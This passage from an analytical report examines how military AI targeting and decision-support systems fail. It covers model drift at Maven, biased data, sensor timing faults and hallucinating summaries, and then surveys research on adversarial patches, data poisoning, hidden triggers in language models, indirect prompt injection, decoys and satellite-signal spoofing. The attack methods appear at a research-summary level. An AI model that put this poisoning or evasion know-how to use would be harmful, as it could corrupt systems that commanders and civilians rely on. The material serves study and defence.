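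The best public figure on false alarms comes from The Economist, which reported that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 267 possible targets. Maven would generate that many false detections in an area of about 27 square kilometres. Analysts presumably removed many of them, but that work takes time and attention that the software is meant to save.

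### Decay and the 90-day cycle

A trained model gives the same label to the same image unless someone alters the model, but the things in front of the sensor change. Manson calls the result "algorithmic drift" in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of an army's vehicles. The army then starts welding cages onto them to stop drones, without intending to confuse any software, and the model recognises only 30 percent of the vehicles with cages. If the army refits a tenth of its fleet each month, the model's overall recognition rate falls to 72 percent after three months and 54 percent after six. Its confidence scores may hardly change. Staff in the field also have no correct labels to check the results against, so they may notice only that the enemy seems to have fewer vehicles.

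The 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System through its exercises. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that every 90 days his staff test the algorithms, change them and ask the technology companies to retool them (MeriTalk, 2024). He did not say that a model fails after 90 days, and the reports of his speech give no accuracy figures from before and after a review.

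*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that the corps timed its development cycle to fit its regular exercises, where developers could quickly see whether a change worked. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and had worked with the developers to improve it. In the U.S. Army's *America's Contingency Corps leverages data to advance joint force readiness*, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, then the corps's commander, said that on every deployment the conflict changes "every 60 to 90 days". If he is right, a 90-day cycle is only just fast enough. In the cage example, reviewing the model after 45 days would catch it at 81 percent instead of 72.

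AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Cogbill said the results improve with every cycle, though he still gave Maven a "C". His description of the check leaves some doubt about what improves. Someone stands over an analyst while the software labels an object as a tank, the analyst agrees or disagrees, and the developers get the feedback. The check can reveal false alarms, but not tanks that the software never flagged. It also depends on analysts disagreeing when they should. Kraus quotes an officer who described working through Maven's detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." If some of those detections were wrong, the approvals could go back into the training data as confirmed examples.

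Retraining can work quickly once suitable images are available. In early 2022 Maven's staff collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the companies retrained their algorithms overnight. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10 and 30 percent, began to recover. But according to Kraus, Ukraine began receiving possible targets regularly only in May, about three months after the invasion, once the corps had solved its early technical problems. AI models may therefore perform worst in the first days of a war, even when a force expects them to speed up its operations during that period.

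Much of the delay comes from collecting and labelling data. The Economist reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that Maven's staff narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. The project first asked service members to volunteer to label images, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the pictures. When the team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission.

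The US has since tried to collect data before it needs them. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships, and officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. Striveworks (2026), a company that sells retraining software, claims it updated models within hours during a Navy demonstration on several vessels, but its press release gives no accuracy figures.

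### People and vehicles that the data leave out

Some failures are present from the start because the developers never gave the model the right examples. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines what this could mean for people in a war zone. SIPRI uses "bias" to mean an unintended tendency to favour or disadvantage some groups in a systemic and unfair way. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and brought 15 more together to discuss hypothetical cases. They did not test any system, so the report is useful for identifying how bias might cause harm, but not for estimating how often it does.

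SIPRI describes several routes, in one of which software labels civilians as targets. Many armed groups wear no uniforms, so developers may use proxies, which are indirect signs such as a prepaid phone card or a group of young men carrying weapons. But in some communities civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and men carry guns to hunt or to celebrate. The experts thought that the more a system relies on such behaviour, the more vulnerable it becomes to bias. A house that serves as a command post, unlike a purpose-built weapons store, is a military object only because of how people use it, so a system might mistake a religious gathering at an ordinary house for enemy activity.

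The software may also fail to detect civilians at all, so that a commander underestimates how many people a strike could hurt. SIPRI's examples are a model trained on no pictures of wheelchair users and a system that estimates how many people are present from phone activity. Old data can have the same effect. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a war. In a town of 10,000, software that kept the peacetime figure would leave out up to 1,400 disabled people, some of whom could not get away quickly after a warning.

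An average can hide such a gap. If a model detects 95 percent of people who do not use wheelchairs but only 20 percent of those who do, and wheelchair users are 5 percent of the population, its overall detection rate is still 91 percent. A buyer who asks only for the overall figure will not learn of the problem. Detecting it requires a separate test with enough pictures of wheelchair users, and for some other cases few pictures exist. People rarely surrender in front of a camera, for example, and they do not all raise both arms when they do.

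Missing labels can also endanger a force's own side. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that classifies a friendly army's Soviet-designed T-72 tank as hostile with 89 percent confidence. Many models calculate such scores by giving each label a weight and dividing it by the total, so that the scores add up to 100 percent. If "enemy tank" gets a weight of 8.9, "lorry" 0.7 and "bus" 0.4, the score for "enemy tank" is 89 percent. If the model also has a label for "friendly tank", that label gets 8.9 too, because the two tanks look the same, and the score for "enemy tank" drops to 47 percent for the same picture. The 89 percent showed only that "enemy tank" fit the picture better than "lorry" or "bus", not that the tank was likely to be hostile.

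Friendly and enemy T-72s look the same in pictures, so more pictures would not help the model tell them apart. The staff would need other information, such as the reported positions of friendly units, and would also have to know that the model had no label for friendly tanks.

### Faults that produce normal-looking data

Small faults are more dangerous than large ones because their results look reasonable. Large faults are often easy to spot. If a program swaps latitude and longitude, a truck filmed in Baghdad appears in the Black Sea near Crimea, and somebody will probably question the location.

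To place an object on a map, software combines each video frame with the drone's recorded position at that moment. If the video clock is five seconds out and the drone is flying at 40 metres per second, the software plots every object 200 metres off. A camera mount that is one degree out of line shifts the plotted position of an object 10 kilometres away by about 175 metres. Neither error makes the image less sharp, so the vision model returns the same score, which measures only how well the object matches its label and not whether its position is right.

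Combining several sensors can make the overall picture less accurate. Suppose two drones film the same truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, and their clocks differ by 30 seconds. The software may then show two trucks 500 metres apart. With more sensors and more vehicles, a small supply run could look like a convoy. If a link fails and the system keeps repeating the last frame, the model will go on detecting a vehicle that has already left.

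Manson describes a simpler fault at sea, where a drop of ocean spray can interrupt a drone boat's tracking of another vessel if the boat has only one camera. A boat with several lenses is less vulnerable. The operator can see when a track is lost, but finding clock and alignment errors takes a deliberate check, such as filming a landmark with known coordinates and seeing where the software puts it. This tests the whole path from camera to map, whereas testing the vision model on stored images would miss these errors.

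### Summaries and plans

Language models fail differently because they produce text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Nothing in that process guarantees that the source reports support the resulting summary. A model may add a date or unit number that isn't in the reports, or drop a qualification, so that "possible launcher, not confirmed" becomes "launcher at the site". Many systems also choose among likely continuations partly at random, so an analyst who asks the same question twice can get two different answers.

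Even a low error rate matters in a long document. If 2 percent of a model's statements have no support in the sources, and the errors are independent, a briefing with 50 statements has a 36 percent chance of containing no unsupported statements. A better model with an error rate of 0.5 percent raises that chance to 78 percent. But readers may check the better model's briefings less often, since they would usually find no errors.

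To measure the error rate of AI summaries, testers would have to compare each statement with the original reports, count those that the reports contradict or do not mention, and count the important facts left out. Public accounts of military trials are usually much less precise. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports false outputs alongside encouraging results. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, Major Jeffrey Wilson of the US Army's V Corps warns that AI tools in Maven can produce inconsistent outputs if a unit does not set them up with clear definitions, instructions and supporting data. His remark comes from experience with an operational system, but he gives no indication of how often this happens.

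In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for attacking a set of targets. The AI tools, which may not have been language models, produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of them would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan. If an officer then needs two minutes to check each plan, the ten AI plans take about 20 minutes in all and the three human plans take 22, so the tools are less than four times as fast per plan. Their advantage shrinks further with every AI plan that the officer has to throw away.

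## Laboratory tests of deliberate manipulation

Researchers have found many ways an opponent could deliberately make AI systems produce wrong outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies these attacks by whether they occur while a model is learning or after it is finished. It also separates attacks that make a system useless from those that make it give particular wrong answers while it otherwise seems to work. The second kind is the greater worry for a commander, because staff will usually stop trusting a system that plainly fails.

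Tests also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a "white-box" test, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and internal settings. In a "black-box" test, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the results. NIST regards white-box tests as a way to study the worst case and black-box tests as more realistic.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | What the commander sees | Why an accuracy test may miss it |
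|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Add or change examples the model learns from | Confident wrong labels for a few kinds of object | The errors affect too few test images to move the average |
| Planting a hidden trigger | Corrupt the training data or the model, then show it the trigger later | Normal results until the trigger appears | No test image contains the trigger |
| Altering an object | Reach the object, and know or guess how the detector works | No box around a real launcher, or boxes around nothing | Testers use pictures of unaltered objects |
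| Falsifying a record | Change the database or get a false report into it | A real building with a false description | The model works correctly on a false entry |
| Planting misleading text | Publish or send something a language model will read | A fluent summary, perhaps with a source | Testers supply honest documents |

### Altered objects seen from above

An object detector scores each part of an image for how likely it is to contain an object. An attacker with a copy of the detector can put a coloured patch on a picture of a vehicle, measure how changes to the patch affect the score, and keep the changes that lower it. A person still sees a vehicle with an odd patch on its roof. To work outside the computer, the patch must also lower the score when it is printed and seen in glare, at a distance and from different angles.

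In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, a public detector that they had trained to find cars from above. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or makes false detections, was 56 on unaltered pictures and 6 when they digitally added an optimised patch to each car's roof.

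Part of that drop came from covering the roof. A patch with a random pattern lowered the precision score to 20, which accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. The detector's confidence supports this better than its precision does, since the random patch cut confidence by 29 percent and the optimised one by 73 percent. Simulated bad weather alone lowered the precision score from 56 to 34.

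In the physical tests, researchers put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street scene, roof patches reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. Strips laid around the car had lowered confidence the most in the digital tests, but here they left it at 43 percent in one case and 75 percent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only when they are in the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. In a car park, roof patches left confidence at between 21 and 75 percent of normal.

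Whether a patch makes a car disappear from the screen depends on the software's confidence threshold. Suppose the software normally gives the car a score of 0.90 and draws a box around anything that scores above 0.50. A patch that leaves 20 percent of the confidence lowers the score to 0.18 and removes the box, while one that leaves 75 percent lowers it to about 0.68 and the box stays.

The count of 7,351 video frames overstates the amount of evidence, because at 25 frames a second they amount to less than five minutes of film, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), by Du and colleagues, so the two papers should probably count as one physical experiment. Du and colleagues concluded that such attacks are a realistic threat, although light, weather, season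 and distance change how well they work.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They made patches for four versions of another public detector, Faster R-CNN. In digital tests, the larger patches cut one version's precision from 0.45 to zero and another's from 0.71 to 0.02. The team then printed patches, fixed some to a Jeep and laid others on the ground in the California desert, and recorded 22 drone videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

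The team suspects that scale was the main problem. They had designed one patch, 160 pixels wide, on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it represented a square 48 metres wide, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In a separate digital test, resizing either the patch or the picture to 89.5 percent cancelled the effect. Training some patches on pictures of varying size did not help.

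Hartnett and colleagues say the real-world threat may be overstated, but they warn that their tests were not comprehensive. Their patches worked in close-up phone pictures, which suggests that the printing was not at fault. The two physical experiments suggest that a roof patch can weaken a detector the attacker knows well when the images are taken from the height of a low-flying drone. They don't show that it would work on images from a high-altitude drone or a satellite.

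The desert team's digital results also show that a patch can do harm even when it hides few vehicles. In the version that cut precision from 0.71 to 0.02, recall (the share of real vehicles that the detector finds) fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. But the detector drew large numbers of boxes around nothing, so a commander would see a cluttered screen and might not know which boxes marked real vehicles.

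Attackers who lack a copy of the detector have two main options. They can query it repeatedly, and recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. This is feasible against a commercial service, but an army can hardly submit 1,000 pictures to an enemy's classified system and read the scores. Attackers can also design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that digital camouflage cut a standard detection score by at least 47 percent on detectors whose inner workings the attacker could not access. Its physical test was much less demanding than battlefield conditions, since the researchers projected the patterns onto three-dimensional models on a white board and photographed them with a smartphone.

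Many studies never test their attacks physically. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) notes that several earlier projects on aerial images tested their patches only digitally. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) limits its patterns to a fixed set of colours, which makes them more like real camouflage, but it explicitly does not claim that they hide anything in the physical world.

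An optimised patch is also only worth making if it works better than simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. An army might likewise cover its equipment with tarpaulins instead of using optimised patches.

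### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning takes place earlier, while developers are collecting examples. If an attacker mislabels a large share of the training images, the model gets worse at everything, and developers will usually notice the drop in routine accuracy tests. A targeted attack is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker trains a model to label one new type of launcher as a lorry, and only 5 of the 10,000 test images show that type. The attack lowers measured accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to raise suspicion.

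A hidden trigger, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when a particular signal is present. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model learned to apply the false label to any new picture containing the patch. Researchers later used sunglasses and earrings to trigger errors in face recognition. On a launcher, the trigger might be a painted mark. The attacker would need to corrupt the training data or the model beforehand, then get the mark into the camera's view.

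Some attackers may be able to poison a model without breaking into any system. Vassilev and colleagues describe software that detects attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain it on recent readings because the equipment's behavior changes over time, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensor readings during retraining can teach the software to accept them as normal. Maven's developers also retrain on recent data, which suggests that an opponent could in principle influence the model by choosing what its cameras see, although the example comes from factories rather than battlefields. Analysts who label the images correctly would stop the simplest versions of this attack, but NIST also lists "clean-label" attacks, which work with correct labels but typically need more poisoned examples.

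Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a language model's training text to poison it. Developers take much of that text from the public web, so in 2023 Carlini and colleagues examined whether anyone could control such a share. One result, as summarised in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), was that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text from Wikipedia, or about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training dataset. The estimate did not cover how much poisoned text an attacker would need to affect a large model.

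Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data matters more than their share of it. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), using far more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

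The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. At the 0.1 percent share used in earlier research, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

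The researchers found the same pattern when they further trained existing models. In one test, they taught Meta's public model Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model also did about as well on standard language tests as an unpoisoned one, so a buyer who relied on those tests would see no reason for concern.

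These experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a military assistant misjudge a rival. Gibberish is easy to spot, but summaries that consistently played down one army's movements could mislead a staff for months. Souly and colleagues do not know whether a more complex behaviour would need more documents. They also did not test whether a trigger planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger. Earlier studies of whether such triggers persist had mixed results.

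In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical successful attack in war, in which a model behaves normally in testing but recommends allied forces as targets under certain conditions. They write that researchers have observed the underlying failures in experiments and that these "could plausibly" affect military operations, but they do not describe a case in which one has.

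### False records and misleading text

Falsifying a record requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker might break into the target database, recruit someone who can edit it, or plant a false report that an honest analyst enters. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to ordinary cybersecurity, but a falsified record can have the same effect on the commander as a poisoned model. In the example of the walled yard, the AI could correctly locate the building and retrieve its entry, but the entry would still list it as a "rocket store".

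Testing the model will not find this error, and a small audit of the records probably won't either. Suppose an attacker changes 10 entries in a database of 20,000. If staff check 200 entries at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of finding any of the false ones. Reviewing recent changes would be more efficient, but only if the database records who made each change and why.

Attackers have another way to manipulate a language model's output when software retrieves documents for the model, as is common. The software finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker can plant a false claim in those documents, or text that the model may treat as an instruction. NIST calls the second attack indirect prompt injection. Neither attack requires access to the model or its training data, but the attacker must be able to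 put text where the system will search.

Some of those places are open to anyone. In a hypothetical example, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts in which civilians report unusual military movements. An opponent could write such posts. If one person wrote 20 of them, a summary might describe "multiple local reports", although together they are worth no more than one as evidence. As in the launcher example, the checks would depend on each other, but the sources would look varied to anyone who glanced at the list.

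The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims, has raised similar worries about public chatbots. Some researchers suspect that the sites are aimed more at AI systems than at people. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) put their own questions to four chatbots and found false claims in about 5 percent of answers and references to the network in about 8 percent.

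The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network was known to spread, so its figure does not estimate how often an ordinary user would see one. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of successful manipulation, and they argue that chatbots cite the network mainly where reliable sites have published little. That is only partly reassuring for military users, who often ask about obscure places and events a few hours old.

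### From public models to classified systems

Nearly all of these experiments used public models and public data, so their success rates cannot be applied to a classified system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI systems. This is plausible because both rely on the same methods, but a shared weakness may be much harder to exploit in one system than in another.

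An opponent will usually know less about a military detector than Woo and Lee knew about theirs. Armed forces can also restrict who adds training data, compare data from several kinds of sensor and ask analysts to review the results. None of the aerial experiments included an analyst, who might have noticed a bright printed sheet on a vehicle's roof.

Secrecy protects a military less when it buys a model trained elsewhere. A commercial language model may have been trained on poisoned web pages before it was installed on a classified network. The aerial detectors in the tests were also first trained on ordinary public photographs, and any poisoned photographs could affect military detectors built the same way. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether classified systems resist attack, so the public has little basis for judging whether those systems are more or less vulnerable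 than the ones in the experiments.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against altered objects. Developers generate attacks during training and show the model the altered pictures with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computing power and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The value of hardening a detector against adversarial patches depends on how often the opponent uses them. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 90 percent of launchers without patches but only 20 percent of those with them, while a hardened detector finds 80 percent and 60 percent. The hardened detector finds more launchers overall only if more than a fifth of them carry patches.

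Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to the input and uses the model's most frequent answer. It can guarantee that changes below a certain size will not alter the result, but only for some images, and it may reduce accuracy. A patch that covers most of a roof could easily exceed that size. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check how a network will respond to a range of inputs, but large networks require too much computation.

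Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers defeated 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and that another team defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed specifically for them. A supplier's claim that its model resists known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the model is secure. Hiring attackers who know how the defence works is a better test. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether a vehicle flickers in and out of detection across video frames, but they did not test the idea.

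Developers can defend against poisoning by removing training examples that look unusual. This works better when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data than when they have corrupted only a few examples. Some tools search a finished model for hidden triggers, but many assume that the trigger has a fixed pattern. One method trains a second model to recognise corrupted models, which requires thousands of example models.

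Developers can also split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. With 50 models, 10 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 10 votes. But 250 documents spread evenly would put five in every part, and the method could no longer guarantee that poisoning won't change the outcome, even if five were too few for the attack to work. Each model is also trained on only a fiftieth of the data, so it is likely to be less accurate.

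NIST also recommends ordinary security measures, such as limiting who can change training data and recording where the data came from. Digital signatures can help, and armed forces could use them for target records too. A signature can show who filed a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but it doesn't protect against a record that was false when its author signed it.

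## Decoys, jamming and false signals in the field

Unlike the laboratory researchers, armies at war seldom have a copy of the enemy's detector to practise on. They mostly rely on cheaper methods, such as dummy equipment, paint, radio noise and false positions. On January 26, 2026, for example, a Russian drone struck what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that both outside analysts and the Russian unit confirmed it was a full-scale model.

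The strike is good evidence that Ukraine used a decoy. It does not show that the decoy fooled an AI system, since a person watching the drone's video could have made the same mistake. It also does not show that the decoy affected the crew's decision, because they might have suspected a fake and attacked anyway. Evidence of deception in the field therefore has to support three separate claims: that someone tried to deceive, that an AI system gave a wrong output as a result, and that a commander then decided differently.

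### Dummy equipment and camouflage in Ukraine

Britain sends Ukraine flat-packed decoys that crews can assemble within hours and that are printed with images of real vehicles. As many as 30 accompany each real vehicle, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), citing The Times. If Russian forces could not tell the decoys from the real vehicle, a strike on one of the 31 objects would have a 3 percent chance of hitting the real one. On average, they would have to hit 16 objects to destroy it.

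A printed panel may fool a camera but not a radar or a heat sensor. Euromaidan Press also reports that some newer decoys therefore include radar and infrared reflectors, and others have motorised turrets. If a decoy fools both the camera and the radar, combining the two helps little, as with the 50 decoys in the launcher example.

Recognition software gives a decoy the wrong label, even though the image is sharp and the position is correct. After a strike, the software may also record the decoy as a destroyed tank, so staff underestimate the enemy's remaining strength. Camouflage keeps the software from labelling real equipment at all. *Russian Forces Deploy Artificial Trees to Mask Antennas From Ukrainian Drones* (Khomenko, 2026) describes Russian covers shaped like trees and logs.

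In 2024 the Associated Press' *Operation False Target* described a Russian factory that was building hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. The defenders' sensors correctly detect the drones, but the defenders must still work out which ones carry warheads.

Most of the drones that hit decoys in this war have probably had human pilots. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and only about 10,000 of them, roughly half a percent, definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Jamming can cut the radio link that a pilot needs to steer, and it has since pushed pilots towards software (Reuters, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Jamming therefore gives both armies more reason to develop camouflage that works against software.

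Estimates of how well such camouflage works come largely from companies that sell drones. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times. He gave no count of targets, and "capture" could mean finding a target or locking onto one that a pilot has already found. He also thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, when targets are in the open.

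Azhnyuk, of the rival maker The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using the company's products had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, and that the software could follow targets through shadows and tree cover. Both men could be right, because a hit rate leaves out vehicles that nobody found. If software found 45 of 100 vehicles and drones hit 80 percent of those, 64 vehicles would survive, including the 55 that the software missed.

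A Ukrainian National Guard commander said his unit's tests of automatic lock-on were inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from its background, Euromaidan Press reports. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says the software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but adds that developers must keep supplying new battlefield data. A trial with a known number of hidden vehicles would be better evidence than any of these statements.

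### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

Around the end of May 2026, photographs spread of Russian supply trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls on almost every surface, including the tyres. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the patterns to the "dazzle" paint on First World War ships, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The patterns make a truck easier for people to see, so they make sense mainly if Russian crews worry more about detection by software than by people.

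The Russians had some reason to paint their trucks, because Ukraine was sending drones up to 200 kilometres behind the front to destroy them. One type, the Hornet, reportedly lets an operator pick a target that AI may have flagged and leave the drone to finish the attack. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look unlike the classifier's training images, which is a deliberate distribution shift. But he expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks and the Russians would then have to change the paint.

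Newdick notes that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint may not affect infrared cameras at all. According to a comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the result depends partly on whether crews combine the paint with thermal camouflage.

These arguments about how detectors work are sensible, but they are not measurements. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the stripes will not stop his forces from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He would have reason to say this even if it were false. His claim could also be true even if the paint fools the software, because a human pilot can attack a truck the software missed.

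There is slightly better evidence for an older trick, laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers, which Russian crews began doing in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her job gave her reason to know how such models behave, but she gave no error rates and did not claim that the tyres had saved a bomber.

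### False positions at sea

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from very faint radio signals. Jamming drowns those signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position or gives an erratic one. Spoofing sends the receiver false signals, which may make it calculate a wrong position without any sign of an error. A drone with a spoofed receiver will record the wrong location for everything it films.

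At sea, a ship with a spoofed receiver can mislead others without its crew intending to. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). As the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains, a spoofed ship broadcasts its false position over AIS, and receivers along the coast pick it up.

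An attacker can also broadcast a false AIS signal for a ship that isn't there. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) warns that attackers have placed fake AIS echoes near ships' courses to try to make the ships turn or change speed. It tells crews to give priority to radar and what they can see.

Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by interference in and around the Gulf over four days in June 2025. Interference grew sharply when the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Within 24 hours, Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf, some of which appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. On March 7 it counted more than 1,650, in at least 30 clusters. The company calls this jamming, although a ship that appears at an airport suggests spoofing.

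Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites a second assessment, reported by Wired, that also counted about 1,100 ships with corrupted positions. It strengthens Windward's count only if it used separate data. Neither figure measures how many people or military systems accepted the corrupted positions as true.

Many of the errors are obvious. The tanker Asprouda's reported speed was 102.2 knots, though such ships usually travel at about 16, according to DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*. Software that rejected tanker speeds above 30 knots would catch this error, but it would accept a false track that moved along a shipping lane at 14 knots. gCaptain reports that spoofing near the coast of the United Arab Emirates has distorted the data that maritime intelligence firms depend on.

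Military software can inherit these errors when it combines sources. In the Iran war, Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If such a picture includes AIS data, a ship's false position can appear beside accurate radar tracks, and a commander may be unable to tell that it came only from the ship's own broadcast.

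It is hard to say how much the false positions changed anyone's decisions. Crossings of the Strait of Hormuz fell from 120 on February 26 to five on March 4, but ships were also facing missiles, drones and explosions, and many captains would have stayed away even with accurate positions.

### How a false track can implicate a third state

Suppose states A and B are at war, and a patrol ship from neutral state C is two miles outside A's waters. B spoofs satellite signals to protect its ports from A's drones. The motive is realistic, since Windward reports persistent jamming at all of Russia's oil export ports to deter drone attacks. The false signals also shift the patrol ship's reported position by five miles. On A's screens, the ship appears to be three miles inside A's waters and heading for a naval base, so A's software flags it as a threat.

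A second ship from C sails nearby and reports a position shifted by the same amount. The same false signals produced both reports, so the second is not independent evidence that C has sent a force into A's waters, even though it seems to confirm this.

A coastal radar would be a better check, because it measures the ship's position from a fixed site without using satellites. It would show the patrol ship five miles from its AIS position. But A's staff could attribute the mismatch either to someone spoofing signals in the area or to C's crew falsifying the ship's position to hide what it is doing. By Fearon's logic, A would learn very little from a denial by C.

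A false signal can also cause a real intrusion. If C's crew turns to avoid a fake echo and crosses into A's waters, A's radar will correctly show the ship there, but A could misjudge why it came. If A then fired on the ship, believing it was repelling an attack, C might see an unprovoked act of war. This case is hypothetical, but a later section covers a ship that was misidentified in 2026.

### Plans to attack an opponent's AI

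Chinese military writers have discussed attacks on AI for years. PLA Daily (2020), the Chinese military's official newspaper, published a warning that algorithms built on large datasets remain vulnerable to data poisoning, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. The writer also feared that a misjudgement in automated strategic decisions could be devastating.

By 2025 the newspaper was describing "counter-AI warfare" against three targets, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). Attacks on data include decoys, corrupted examples and coatings that change a vehicle's radar or heat signature. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that keep the enemy's processors busy.

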